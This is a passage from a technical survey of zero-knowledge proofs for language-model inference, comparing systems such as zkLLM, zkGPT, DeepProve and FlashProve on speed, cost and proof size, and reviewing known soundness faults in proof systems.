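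Both systems require cryptographers to write a proof for each kind of layer. In March 2025, Polyhedra's *New Compiler, zkPyTorch, Accelerates Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Machine Learning* announced a tool that converts ordinary models written in PyTorch, the most common neural-network library, into a form that Polyhedra's prover accepts. The company reported about 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single CPU core. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than four hours. Polyhedra later added batch proofs, each covering several generated tokens.

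### DeepProve: checking a finished answer

How a proof is extended from one token to a whole answer matters more than any of these savings. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days for commitments. The estimate multiplies the 803 seconds of proving and the 986 seconds of commitment by 2,000. The 23 days are a mistake, because the weights do not change from token to token and need to be committed to only once. The 18 days would be needed only if each token were proved separately, which is avoidable.

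A language model writes one token at a time. It reads the text so far, scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If each step reads the whole text again, a 512-token text requires 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328 token readings. In practice, servers avoid this repetition by storing earlier results in memory, but a proof of that process would also have to show that every value read from memory was the one last written there, which takes a lot of computation.

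DeepProve, from the company Lagrange Labs and several universities, instead proves that the finished text is correct. Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat" and the answer is "on the mat", with one token per word. The prover runs the model once over "The cat sat on the" and shows that

- after "sat", the token with the highest score is "on";
- after "on", it is "the";
- after the second "the", it is "mat".

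A single pass gives all three sets of scores, because in these models the scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The scores after "sat" are the same whether or not more text follows.

Together, these checks verify the whole answer. The first confirms that "on" follows from the prompt, the second that "the" follows from the prompt and "on", and each later check does the same for the next word. If the provider changed "on" to "under", the check after "sat" would fail even if all the later words followed correctly from "under". For a 512-token text, the model now processes about 512 tokens instead of 131,328. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so that part of the work still grows with the square of the length. The provider can generate and send the answer at normal speed and deliver the proof later.

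The method as described assumes that the model always picks the token with the highest score. Gailly and colleagues say in DeepProve's README that it covers everything from the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens) to this choice. A service that picks tokens partly at random would have to include its random numbers in the statement it proves, as Sable does. Checking each token doesn't show that the model would have stopped where the answer stops. Sable also proves the stopping rule.

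Gailly and colleagues report about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Xia and colleagues note that both rates are peaks, on the faster of two CPU machines. The README lists lower rates of 67 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3, for 512-token texts on a 24-core server.

Short texts take much longer to prove per token. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 on 32 threads, which took 104 seconds, or about 9 tokens per minute. Going from 4 tokens to 32 increased the time only 1.8-fold, so most of the proving time at this length is fixed. Opening the commitment to the weights probably accounts for much of it. In the related setting of fine-tuning proofs, Xia and colleagues found that this step took nearly as long for 64 tokens as for 2,048. Proving even a one-word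 classification of a short text would therefore involve nearly all of that fixed time.

DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens per minute when the work is split across several machines, about 11 times its single-machine peak. Lagrange runs a network of provers for this purpose, each handling one part of an inference. Splitting the work shortens the wait and reduces the memory each machine needs, but the provider has to pay for all the machines.

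DeepProve uses HyperKZG commitments, according to *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026). HyperKZG is a variant of KZG, so DeepProve relies on a trusted setup and would not be secure against a large quantum computer.

### What the earlier systems left out

Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system to prove full language-model inference efficiently. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and say zkLLM covers only specific components such as softmax.

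The criticism of zkGPT is largely right. Its proof starts from the embeddings, which it treats as public, so it does not cover the conversion of the prompt's words into those numbers. A customer would need the model's embedding table to check that step. Qu and colleagues list four matrix multiplications for each of GPT-2's 12 blocks (a block is one round of attention and feed-forward layers), but not the final multiplication that gives each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary its score. The table for that step holds almost a third of GPT-2's weights, and without the scores the proof does not establish which word comes next. Qu and colleagues also say that zero knowledge "can be incorporated" with masking polynomials, so the 21.8 seconds probably do not include it.

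Describing zkGPT as "single token" is less fair, because Xia and colleagues infer from the sizes of its matrices that it processed 32 tokens in one pass. The token count affects DeepProve's claim to be 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work. The README gives zkGPT's speed as about 0.05 tokens per second, or one token every 21.8 seconds. If the pass counts as 32 tokens, zkGPT proves 88 tokens per minute and DeepProve's peak rate is only twice as high, though DeepProve proves more of the computation for each token.

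The zkLLM paper states that its proof covers the entire inference process. The 803-second proving time is for a full pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and most of the model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. zkLLM proves a pass over some text but lacks the step from that pass to a certified answer.

DeepProve may not have been first, either. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which proves a whole transcript at once, appeared a few months before DeepProve's paper. Xia and colleagues list zkAgent at about 0.30 seconds per generated token for 512 tokens of GPT-2, slightly faster than DeepProve's peak speed. But Lagrange had announced proofs of 1,024-token GPT-2 sequences before either paper was published.

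### Why more processor threads stop helping

In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) ran zkGPT on a 192-core machine. Proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the 0.095 seconds it took to generate the response. Using more than 16 threads did not make the prover faster.

Using more than sixteen threads doesn't speed up the prover, because sixteen already use all the main memory bandwidth. In each round of a sumcheck, the prover reads through a very large table and does only a little arithmetic on each entry. Because the tables are so large, the prover also needs more memory than an A100 GPU has (40 or 80 GB). Its peak use was 240.5 GB for 64 tokens and 532.4 GB for 256.

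zkComposer divides the model into groups of layers and makes a separate proof for each group. The danger is that a dishonest prover could end one proof with one set of numbers and start the next with another. To prevent this, the prover commits once to the values at each boundary, and the proofs on both sides use the same commitment. It makes these commitments in order and can then work on all the proofs at the same time. Random masks keep the boundary values secret.

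Splitting the layers into 12 groups and proving them in parallel on 192 cores was up to 4.83 times faster than zkGPT. Splitting the text as well raised the maximum speedup to 6.84 times. The prover can instead make the smaller proofs one after another, which reduces peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1 but gives up the benefit of parallel work.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to single layers. Each layer has two proofs of about 3.5 KB each, one for attention and one for the feed-forward part. A chain of hashes links the layers, and a 12-layer model needs about 83 KB in total. The chain only helps a verifier who checks every link. Wang also suggests that an auditor short of time could check only the most sensitive layers, but a provider who knew which layers the auditor skipped could cheat on those undetected.

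NanoZK's speed at realistic sizes is still a projection. Wang measured complete blocks only up to a width of 128 (the number of values that represent each token), where one block took 94.2 seconds on a CPU. At GPT-2's width of 768, the paper projects 68 seconds per block on a GPU, or about two minutes for the whole model on 12 GPUs. The whole-model estimate assumes that the layers run in parallel, but on the CPU, using one worker per layer gave a speedup of only 2.66 times because the workers competed for the processor's shared cache.

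### The results side by side

| System and model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s | Under 200 kB | – |
| zkLLM, GPT-2, run by Qu and colleagues | 124 million | One pass | One A100 GPU | 15.8 s | 126 KB | 0.54 s |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 124 million | The 12 blocks in one pass, probably over 32 tokens | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | 101 KB | 0.35 s |
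| zkGPT, GPT-2, run by Sanjaya and colleagues | 124 million | One pass over 64 tokens | 192-core CPU server | 147.7 s | – | – |
| zkPyTorch, Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | One token | One CPU core | About 150 s | – | – |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 124 million | A finished 512-token text, including the choice of each token | 24-core CPU server | 7.6 min | 10.7 MiB | 1.3 s |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | 270 million | The same | The same | 19 min | 27 MiB | 4.3 s |
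| NanoZK, one block of width 128 | About 0.2 million | One block | One CPU | 94.2 s | 5.7 KB | 1.7 s |

Only the two DeepProve rows can be compared directly. They use the same machine and text length and prove the same statement, and Gemma 3, with 2.2 times as many weights, took 2.5 times as long. The zkLLM and zkGPT results on GPT-2 come from the same paper but were run on very different hardware. The zkPyTorch row can't be compared with any other because it uses a single core and counts one token, and the NanoZK row covers only a tiny fraction of a model. The two zkGPT rows are also hard to reconcile, since the original result is 0.68 seconds per token and the later one, on a much bigger machine, is 2.3. Either the inferred length of 32 tokens is too high or the prover takes more time per token on longer texts. Wang says that no comparison on the same hardware is possible because neither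 zkGPT nor zkLLM has released its code, but Qu and colleagues published the zkGPT code and ran zkLLM themselves.

DeepProve is the newest system in the table, but per weight and per token, its 7.6 minutes for GPT-2 are about 240 times as long as zkLLM's 803 seconds. Much of the gap is because DeepProve ran on a CPU and zkLLM on a GPU, and small models also need more rounding and lookups per weight. Solberg puts Sable at 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM by the same measure, but Sable ran on a newer GPU and its proofs are not zero-knowledge.

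DeepProve's verifier takes more than a second for GPT-2, while Sanjaya and colleagues' server generated 64 tokens with the same model in less than a tenth of a second. For a model this small, anyone with the weights and a fast machine can check an answer sooner by running the model again.

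## FlashProve: proving a 400-billion-parameter model

Customers of a closed model can't rerun it because they don't have the weights, and few people could rerun a very large open model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion weights and takes up 232 GB of memory even in a 4-bit version. Anthropic's FlashProve proves that Maverick's committed weights produced a given reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, credits the work to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL in Lausanne, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains. The release includes the code and machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security. Constantin quotes Anthropic as calling it "intermediate progress".

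The only earlier proof of the same model came from an open-source system called VerInf. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of FlashProve's technical report, says VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove a pass over 1,000 tokens on one DGX Spark, a desktop computer from Nvidia. The proof was 93.6 GB, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores. FlashProve needs about 9 seconds of GPU time for the same number of tokens when it processes many requests together. Part of that gap comes from the hardware, since FlashProve's H100 GPU reads its memory about 12 times as fast as a DGX Spark. The two tests also did not prove exactly the same thing. But proof size doesn't depend on the machine's speed, and FlashProve's proofs are about 5,000 times smaller, at 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request.

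### Committing to the weights

The provider first encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes, and the provider keeps about 2.15 GB of data from it for later use. Each customer downloads about 6.5 MB once, made up of the commitment, a proof the provider made at the same stage, and a small linking proof.

FlashProve builds its commitments and proofs from hash functions instead of elliptic curves. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) places it in the same family as the proofs behind Starknet, a network that bundles blockchain transactions. Like other hash-based systems, FlashProve needs no trusted setup, and Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers.

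One commitment supports about 16 million requests, roughly 2²⁴. The limit probably exists to protect the weights. Each proof opens a few positions of the encoded weights, and random padding keeps the values there from revealing the weights themselves. Suppose a provider hides the weight 5 with the random number 30 by encoding them as the line 5 + 30x. A customer who sees the value at x = 1, which is 35, learns nothing about the weight, because a weight of 6 with padding of 29 would also give 35. A second customer sees the value at x = 2, which is 65. If the two customers share their values, they can subtract one from the other to get the padding, 30, and then work out the weight, 5. More padding allows more openings, but any fixed amount can protect the weights for only a limited number of them.

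The limit of 16 million requests hardly matters for a single GPU, because one H100 would need almost five years to reach it at FlashProve's best reliable speed. A provider with 1,000 GPUs making proofs would reach it in under two days and then need another 39 minutes to make a new commitment. That time is trivial, but fresh padding changes the published value, so customers could no longer tell that the weights were unchanged. The provider would have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights or, for an open model, reveal the padding so that anyone could check.

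### Proving and checking one request

After the model generates a reply, the provider's prover runs the finished text through the model again and records the matrix products, the roundings and the outputs of the non-linear functions. It then proves that these steps used the committed weights and followed the model's rules. The underlying protocol is an interactive oracle proof, in which the verifier reads only a few random positions of the prover's long messages. The prover hashes these messages and applies the Fiat–Shamir transform to turn the exchange into one file. The system aims for 128-bit security, so a cheating prover should need around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

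To check the file, the customer needs the commitment, the input and the output, but not a GPU or the weights. Many services add their own instructions before the customer's text. The proof covers the model's entire input, so a service using FlashProve would have to show the customer those instructions too.

Verifying a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an auditor with many proofs does better to give each thread its own proof. Twenty-four proofs could then take little more than 21 seconds, if memory isn't a bottleneck, instead of nearly seven minutes when verified one after another on all 24 threads.

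This is slow compared with running the model on a GPU, where 1,024 tokens take roughly an eighth of a second of one H100's time, but fast compared with running it on the customer's own processor. A pass over 1,024 tokens needs about 35 trillion multiplications and additions, which would take one thread nearly six minutes at 100 billion operations a second. The customer would also need the weights and 232 GB of memory to hold them. Rerunning the model was the quicker check for GPT-2, but for Maverick, checking the proof is quicker unless the customer owns a rack of GPUs.

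### Proving the experts that ran without naming them

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one shared expert that always runs and 128 others. A small component called the router scores those 128 for each token, and the layer runs the one with the highest score. About 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active for any one token.

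FlashProve records only the experts that ran, along with the router's choice. Running all the experts and multiplying the unused results by zero would be simpler, but it would mean proving about 24 times as much arithmetic. Because FlashProve leaves out the unused experts, its proof must show that the router chose correctly. Otherwise, a provider could save money or change the answer by sending tokens to the wrong expert. According to 孙, the proof shows this while hiding which expert each token used. This secrecy helps protect the model's weights, since knowing that expert 37 scored higher than the other 127 on a particular token reveals something about the router, and that information would add up over millions of tokens.

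FlashProve's exact method may differ, but the tools already described are enough to do this. Take two experts with a single weight each, 5 for expert 0 and 7 for expert 1. The polynomial

w(e) = 5 + 2e

gives the weight of expert e. If the router picks expert 1, the prover commits to a selector, a list with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for the other. Its polynomial is s(e) = e. The weight that the layer used is then

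s(0)·w(0) + s(1)·w(1) = 0·5 + 1·7 = 7

This is a sum of products, so sumcheck can handle it. The prover sends g(e) = 5e + 2e², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The verifier draws a random point, say e = 4, and computes g(4) = 52, which should equal s(4)·w(4) = 4 × 13.

The prover opens the commitment to the weights at a point that blends the two experts. The opened value, w(4) = 13, is −3 times the weight of expert 0 plus 4 times the weight of expert 1. The verifier would ask for the same blend if the router had picked expert 0. Only the selector's value would change, from 4 to −3, and the prover can hide that value with a random mask.

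The prover still has to show that the selector contains exactly one 1 and otherwise zeros, and that the 1 belongs to the expert with the highest score. To prove the score is the highest, it subtracts each of the other 127 scores from the selected expert's score and shows that no difference is negative, using the same kind of range check as for rounding.

The model's structure is public, because the verifier has to know which calculation it is checking. A customer can see how many layers and experts the model has and how wide they are. This reveals nothing new about an open model, but the developer of a closed model may regard those numbers as a trade secret and would have to disclose them to use FlashProve in its present form.

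### Streaming the weights and sharing the work

The model's 232 GB of weights don't fit on an 80 GB GPU, so FlashProve keeps them in the host computer's memory and loads them onto the GPU a segment at a time. This takes about 290 GB of host memory in total, but it lets the provider make proofs on a single GPU, separately from the multi-GPU servers that answer customers.

Using a mixture-of-experts model reduces the prover's arithmetic but not by much the amount of data it must load. A request of 1,024 tokens sends an average of eight tokens to each expert in a layer, so nearly every expert is used, and the prover must load almost the whole model for even one request. An H100's connection to host memory carries at most about 64 GB a second, so each pass over the weights takes at least 3.6 seconds. Opening the commitment probably involves the whole model too, since opening it at a random point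 combines the weights of all the experts.

The remedy is to prove up to 64 requests together. FlashProve runs some of their steps in parallel on the GPU and uses one set of queries to the weight commitment for the whole batch. 孙 reports about 58 seconds for a single request and 223 seconds for a batch of 24. If each batch takes a fixed amount of time plus the same additional time for each request, these figures imply about 51 seconds fixed and 7.2 seconds per request.

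That simple rule fits the third measurement quite well: it predicts 510 seconds for a batch of 64, compared with 531 seconds calculated from the 123.31 tokens a second that Razzaq quotes from FlashProve's performance guide. Larger batches soon stop helping much because, with 24 requests, each one's share of the fixed time is already down to about two seconds. By the same rule, even an unlimited batch could not exceed about 143 tokens a second. A batch of 24 reaches about 110 tokens a second, and a batch of 64 would gain only 11% over that and, according to the guide, is unreliable on 80 GB cards.

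Each token takes more work to prove in a bigger model, so tokens per second multiplied by the number of active weights is a fairer measure of speed than tokens per second alone. By that measure, FlashProve in batches of 24 is about 56 times as fast as zkLLM was on its older A100 GPU, and about 1.3 times as fast as Sable, whose proofs are not zero-knowledge. On a single text, FlashProve drops to 17.6 tokens a second, and Sable, working on one 4,096-token text, is almost five times as fast after adjusting for active weights.

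### One token or the whole reply

Press accounts disagree about what each proof covers. Constantin writes that each reply comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* describes a 19 MB proof that verifies one token computed from a 1,024-token context.

The technical report, as 孙 summarises it, supports both descriptions. In the main benchmark, which produced the headline figures, each proof checked only the first token after the prompt, confirming that it had the highest score. The developers also ran a test in which the proof checked every token of the reply, and the proving time did not measurably change.

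It makes sense that the extra checks add almost no work because, as in DeepProve, the prover already has to prove a single pass that gives the scores at every position. To check one more reply token, the prover shows that its score is at least as high as those of the other 200,000 or so entries in Maverick's vocabulary. Sable makes about 26 million lookups per token for the rest of its model. If FlashProve's workload is similar, 200,000 more comparisons would add less than 1%.

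One proof can cover a whole reply of 360 tokens, and it takes about 9 seconds of GPU time when it shares a batch with 23 others. If a proof could cover only one token, the same reply would need 360 proofs and about 56 minutes of GPU time.

The rate of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. The rate in the second test was 39.1 tokens per second, counting only the reply tokens that the proof checked. The ratio of the two rates suggests that replies filled a little over a third of each window, or about 360 tokens.

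### What a million tokens would cost

At 110 tokens a second, one H100 proves 396,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens take about 2.5 GPU-hours. Proving a million tokens therefore costs about 2.5 times the hourly price of an H100. The last column of the table uses an illustrative price of $3 an hour.

| What is counted | Tokens per second per GPU | GPU-hours per million tokens | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
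|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text without a proof | About 7,900 to 10,300 | 0.03 to 0.04 | $0.08 to $0.11 |
| Proofs in batches of 24, all tokens | 110 | 2.5 | $7.60 |
| Proofs in batches of 24, reply tokens only | 39.1 | 7.1 | $21 |
| Proofs one at a time, all tokens | 17.6 | 15.8 | $47 |

The initial commitment adds almost nothing. Spread over 16 million requests, 39 minutes comes to about 0.15 milliseconds each.

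For a million tokens in full windows, the customer must download 977 proofs totaling 18 GB and spend 5.7 hours checking them on one processor thread. The text of a single request is about 4 KB, so its proof is more than 4,000 times as large. That is acceptable for an auditor with a fast connection, but seems impractical for every message in a phone app.

### Throughput and delay

The figure of 110 tokens a second measures one GPU's throughput, not how long a customer waits for a proof. In a batch of 24, each request uses about 9 seconds of GPU time on average, but customers get their proofs only when the whole batch finishes, after 221 to 226 seconds. A customer whose request ran alone would get a proof after 58 seconds, but the request would use more than six times as much GPU time.

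Filling the batch takes time as well. Suppose a request arrives every 10 seconds. The GPU can't keep up if it proves them one at a time, because each proof would take 58 seconds. In batches of 24 it can just keep up, but the first customer in each batch waits 230 seconds for 23 more requests to arrive and then 223 seconds for the proofs, about seven and a half minutes in total. A busier provider would fill its batches faster. Adding GPUs lets it prove more batches at once, but doesn't shorten the 223 seconds each batch takes.

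For this reason FlashProve sends the reply first and the proof later, so for several minutes the customer has no evidence of where the answer came from. 孙 points out that an attacker who has broken into the server can use this delay, because the customer may act on a malicious answer before the check fails, and nobody can take back information leaked through a reply. An evaluator who tests a model over several weeks can easily wait a few minutes, but a coding agent that runs each command as soon as the model suggests it would have to either stop after every step or accept that a check may fail after the command has already run.

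### How large the overhead is

Anthropic puts the proving overhead at 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. The baseline was vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving a batch took about 72 times as long as vLLM needed for the same requests, and about 94 times as long as vLLM needed at the highest load tested. The second figure is higher because vLLM is more efficient under heavy load.

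This baseline is open to dispute. Some accounts describe it as ordinary inference, but 孙 specifies that the comparison covers prefill, the stage in which a server reads the prompt. The two differ little in the main benchmark, because a request with a long prompt and a single output token is almost all prefill. The gap is larger in a normal conversation, because the server reads the prompt's tokens together but writes its reply one token at a time, and each written token usually takes more GPU time than a token it reads.

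Replies lower the prover's relative overhead, because it works from the finished text and treats prompt and reply tokens alike. Suppose writing a token takes the server ten times as much GPU time as reading one. A window with 660 prompt tokens and 360 reply tokens would then take the server about four times as long as a window of the same length containing only prompt tokens. The prover's work would stay the same, so the overhead would fall from 72 to about 17. The factor of ten is an assumption, and the actual factor varies with server load, but the overhead on long replies should be well below the published range.

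Other choices in the comparison could raise the figure. The proof is about a 4-bit model, whereas vLLM ran an 8-bit one. Large providers also tune their serving software more carefully than is typical in benchmarks, and faster ordinary serving makes the proofs relatively slower. The 70 to 95 range is best read as a fair estimate for requests with long prompts and very short replies, such as sorting documents into categories.

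Even on the favourable estimate, proving every request is impractical. For traffic like the benchmark's, a provider with one fully loaded eight-GPU server would need about 750 more GPUs to do it. Proving 1% of requests would take seven or eight more, nearly doubling the hardware. At an overhead of 17 times, proving the same 1% would add about a sixth to the bill, which a provider might well pay for customers who need evidence.

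### The limits of the prototype

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, including both prompt and reply. A provider can't avoid this limit by splitting a long conversation into pieces, because each token depends on all the text before it, and a proof of only the last 1,024 tokens would cover a run of the model without the earlier text. The limit doesn't seem inherent in this kind of proof, since Sable handles 16,384 tokens with a dense model, but raising it would require more memory and more computation for attention.

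The proof also covers a particular version of Maverick, which the developers made by converting a third party's published 4-bit weights to integer arithmetic. Song's objection to proving floating-point answers with an integer model therefore applies to FlashProve. A single differing token makes the proof impossible, so the objection is stronger for longer replies. If the integer and floating-point versions agree on 99.9% of tokens, FlashProve can prove about 70% of 360-token replies. If they agree on 99%, it can prove fewer than 3%.

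A provider can avoid the problem by serving the integer model itself, as Solberg intends for Sable. The overhead figures would then hold only if the integer version ran about as fast as vLLM.

Like DeepProve, FlashProve covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Chat services that pick tokens partly at random would have to turn off the randomness, or the proof would have to include the random numbers, as Sable's does. The provider must not be able to choose those numbers, or it could try different ones until it got a reply it liked.

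These limits affect the uses Anthropic mentions differently. Those uses include checks on resellers and compromised servers, and verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A customer of a routing service could already check short answers if the company running the model makes the proofs and the router passes them on. The router can't forge a proof for a model it did not use. If it secretly adds a line to the prompt, the check also fails because the customer's input no longer matches.

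A more ambitious proposal is to prove that a model searched for something and did not find it. In Anthropic's example, as 孙 reports, a company about to release a software patch proves that a named model spent at least a million tokens examining it without finding a vulnerability. The proofs would take about 2.5 GPU-hours, which is little compute for an important release. With the present limit, though, the million tokens would be split across nearly a thousand separate runs, each covering a few hundred words, so the model could easily miss a flaw that depends on two distant parts of a program.

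The company also chooses the prompts. It could ask weak questions, or run two million tokens of attempts and submit only the ones that found nothing, and every proof would still pass. The result would be meaningful only if someone other than the company set the prompts in advance and required a proof for each one.

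## False proofs that passed: soundness in practice

A customer who accepts a FlashProve proof no longer has to trust Intel's or Nvidia's keys, but still relies on the mathematics of the protocol, the parameters its designers chose, the equations that describe the model, and the code that checks the proof. Researchers have found faults in all four in similar systems. Anyone who learns of a soundness fault can exploit it remotely, whereas stealing an attestation key takes physical access to a server.

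### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

In January 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, an attack on the step in which the prover takes its random questions from a hash instead of a live verifier. They attacked a standard argument that combines GKR with a commitment to the inputs. They showed how to construct, for any hash function, a circuit (the sums and products that the proof is about) for which a cheating prover can prove a false output.

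Security arguments for the Fiat–Shamir transform treat the hash as a random function that anyone can query but nobody can write down. A real hash is a short program, and a general-purpose proof system can prove statements about any program, including one that runs this same hash. A cheat who can choose the computation can therefore choose one that works out which questions the verifier will ask. In the small matrix example, a prover who knew that the verifier would draw 4 could forge a polynomial that passed, and here the computation itself provides that knowledge. A larger field doesn't prevent this, because the cheat doesn't have to guess the number.

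The attack can also be hidden. Given any circuit and any output, Khovratovich and colleagues can build a second circuit that computes the same function and for which they can prove that output, whether or not it is correct. Testing the second circuit on ordinary inputs would reveal nothing wrong, so someone has to inspect how it is built.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, calls the attack real but "wildly contrived". His larger complaint, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), is that idealised models of hash functions can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Until 2025, the known failures of Fiat–Shamir all involved protocols that theorists had designed to fail, but this attack involved GKR, which people use. zkGPT, Sable and Polyhedra's prover all rely on it in part.

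An ordinary open model does not seem to be vulnerable. With Llama, for example, Meta fixed the weights and the customer's software fixes the architecture, so a provider cannot plant a special computation. The risk for a closed model is less clear, because the provider chooses the weights, and suitable weights can make a network imitate a logic circuit. Plain GKR commits only to the inputs of a computation, but systems such as zkGPT and Sable also commit to the rounded values from inside the model before they draw their random numbers. To predict those numbers in these systems, the network would have to hash a record of its own run, including the hashing itself. It is hard to see how any network could do that, though this argument is informal. The risk is greater for a service that lets the prover upload its own model architecture or that proves arbitrary programs.

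One repair is to use a hash that takes more sequential steps than any circuit the system accepts, so that no provable computation can contain it. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, instead add a specially built proof-of-work puzzle to the hashing. They prove that the result resists this family of attacks within an idealised model, with little extra work for the prover. A service that offers a few known models has an even simpler option, which is to fix the architecture in the verifier and have an outsider read it.

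Nethermind's *Fiat-Shamir security of FRI and related SNARKs part 1* describes how replacing the verifier with a hash can also weaken a protocol that repeats a modest check many times in parallel. In simplified form, suppose a cheating prover must get lucky in two successive rounds, with a chance of 1 in 2²⁰ each time. Against a live verifier, the chance of passing both is 1 in 2⁴⁰. With a hash, the prover can retry the first round until it succeeds, then keep that result and retry only the second. This takes about 2²¹ attempts, or two million, which a laptop can make in seconds. The defence is to make the chance of success negligible in every round, a property called round-by-round soundness. Solberg's error figure for Sable, 2⁻¹⁰³, is a round-by-round figure.

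### Missing equations

Attacks on the mathematics are rare compared with mistakes in describing the computation. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos et al., 2024) covers 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems, mostly from blockchain projects. The majority were in the circuits, and about 96% of the circuit bugs left the circuit under-constrained, meaning that the programmer had omitted an equation and false values could satisfy the rest.

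A proof that covers where a reply ends, for example, needs a test for the end-of-text marker. Let x be the difference between a token's number and the marker's number. The result z should be 1 if x is zero and 0 otherwise. The prover supplies a helper value v, and the circuit requires

z = 1 − x·v
x·z = 0

If x = 5, modulo 97 as before, an honest prover supplies v = 39, which is 1/5, and gets z = 0. If the programmer forgets the second line, a dishonest prover can supply v = 0, get z = 1, and end the reply wherever it likes. The second line prevents this, because 5 × 1 is not zero.

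Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the omission, because an honest prover always supplies the right v and its proofs pass with or without the second line. Testers have to search for false values that the equations accept. Solberg's randomised search found a missing size limit this way. Solberg also proves on paper that each building block of Sable accepts exactly one output for given inputs. This rules out under-constrained blocks in the design, but the program still has to contain the same equations.

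A proof can also guarantee less than a customer assumes, even when its set of equations is complete. According to Solberg, if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts the proof as valid for the shorter reply. Its optional check of every reply token also doesn't require each token to be the highest-scoring one. Neither is a soundness fault, because FlashProve offers no stronger guarantee. But a provider could delete a warning from the end of a reply and still have a proof that passes.

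Code can fail even when the protocol and the equations are right. Code4rena's *Succinct Findings & Analysis Report* (2026) covers an audit of SP1, a system built by Succinct that proves the execution of ordinary programs. SP1 verifies smaller proofs inside larger ones, and keys identify which computation each inner proof is about. The auditors found that two of SP1's final verifiers accepted proofs that relied on an untrusted set of keys, and rated the problem medium severity. In another finding, the verifier wrongly rejected a class of proofs, a completeness failure that harms honest provers.

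Axiom, which builds a competing system, reports finding a vulnerability in the proof system behind Starknet. FlashProve belongs to the same broad family of proof systems but does not necessarily share the flaw. Axiom expects more such discoveries, because AI models can now read large codebases and find exploitable mistakes faster than the usual defences can. Defenders can use the same models, but a provider who wants to forge proofs has a reason to keep its discoveries secret.

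### The conjectures behind hash-based proofs

Hash-based systems also depend on coding theory. The verifier checks only a few positions in the encoded weights and other tables, so designers need to know how likely those checks are to expose a bad table. To save work, the prover also combines many tables using random coefficients, and the verifier tests the combination. Designers therefore need a guarantee, called a proximity gap, that if the combination is close to a valid encoding, the separate tables are too.

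Everything depends on how many errors the guarantee tolerates. The more it tolerates, the fewer positions the verifier has to open. These are the figures for a Reed–Solomon code with twice as many positions as entries, the type that Sable uses:

| Limit that the designers rely on | Share of wrong positions | Chance that a worse table passes one query | Queries for an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
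| Unique decoding | 25% | 75% | 241 |
| Johnson bound | 29% | 71% | 200 |
| Capacity | 50% | 50% | 100 |

Only one valid table can lie within the unique decoding limit of the committed data. A short list of candidates can lie within the Johnson bound, and mathematicians have proved guarantees up to about this distance. Several deployed systems assumed that the guarantees held beyond this, up to capacity, which roughly halved the number of queries.

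In November 2025, Crites and Stewart proved that assumption false in *On Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*. Their result applies to the conjectures behind FRI, the most widely used protocol of this type, and its newer relative WHIR. They proposed slightly weaker conjectures that their counterexamples do not refute. The result shows that the assumed error bound fails close to capacity, so systems whose designers relied on it have less demonstrated security than their published figures suggest, but it does not give anyone a forged proof.

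Sable avoids the assumption, but its proof is much larger as a result. Solberg uses only proven bounds, so the verifier makes 153 queries. Under the old conjecture, 73 would have been enough. A designer who had chosen 73 queries and claimed Sable's 103 bits of security could now demonstrate only about 65. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on proofs for the Ethereum blockchain, asked development teams to reach 128 bits without unproved conjectures by the end of 2026, with final proofs of at most 300 KiB.

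Nethermind also warns that, beyond the unique decoding limit, FRI alone does not tie the prover to one table if several valid ones lie close to the committed data. A provider might then be able to answer from more than one set of weights. Designers can add a check that singles out one table, or stay within the limit and accept more queries. Song stays within the limit in the main benchmark of FlashProve-Next.

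### What a machine-checked proof covers

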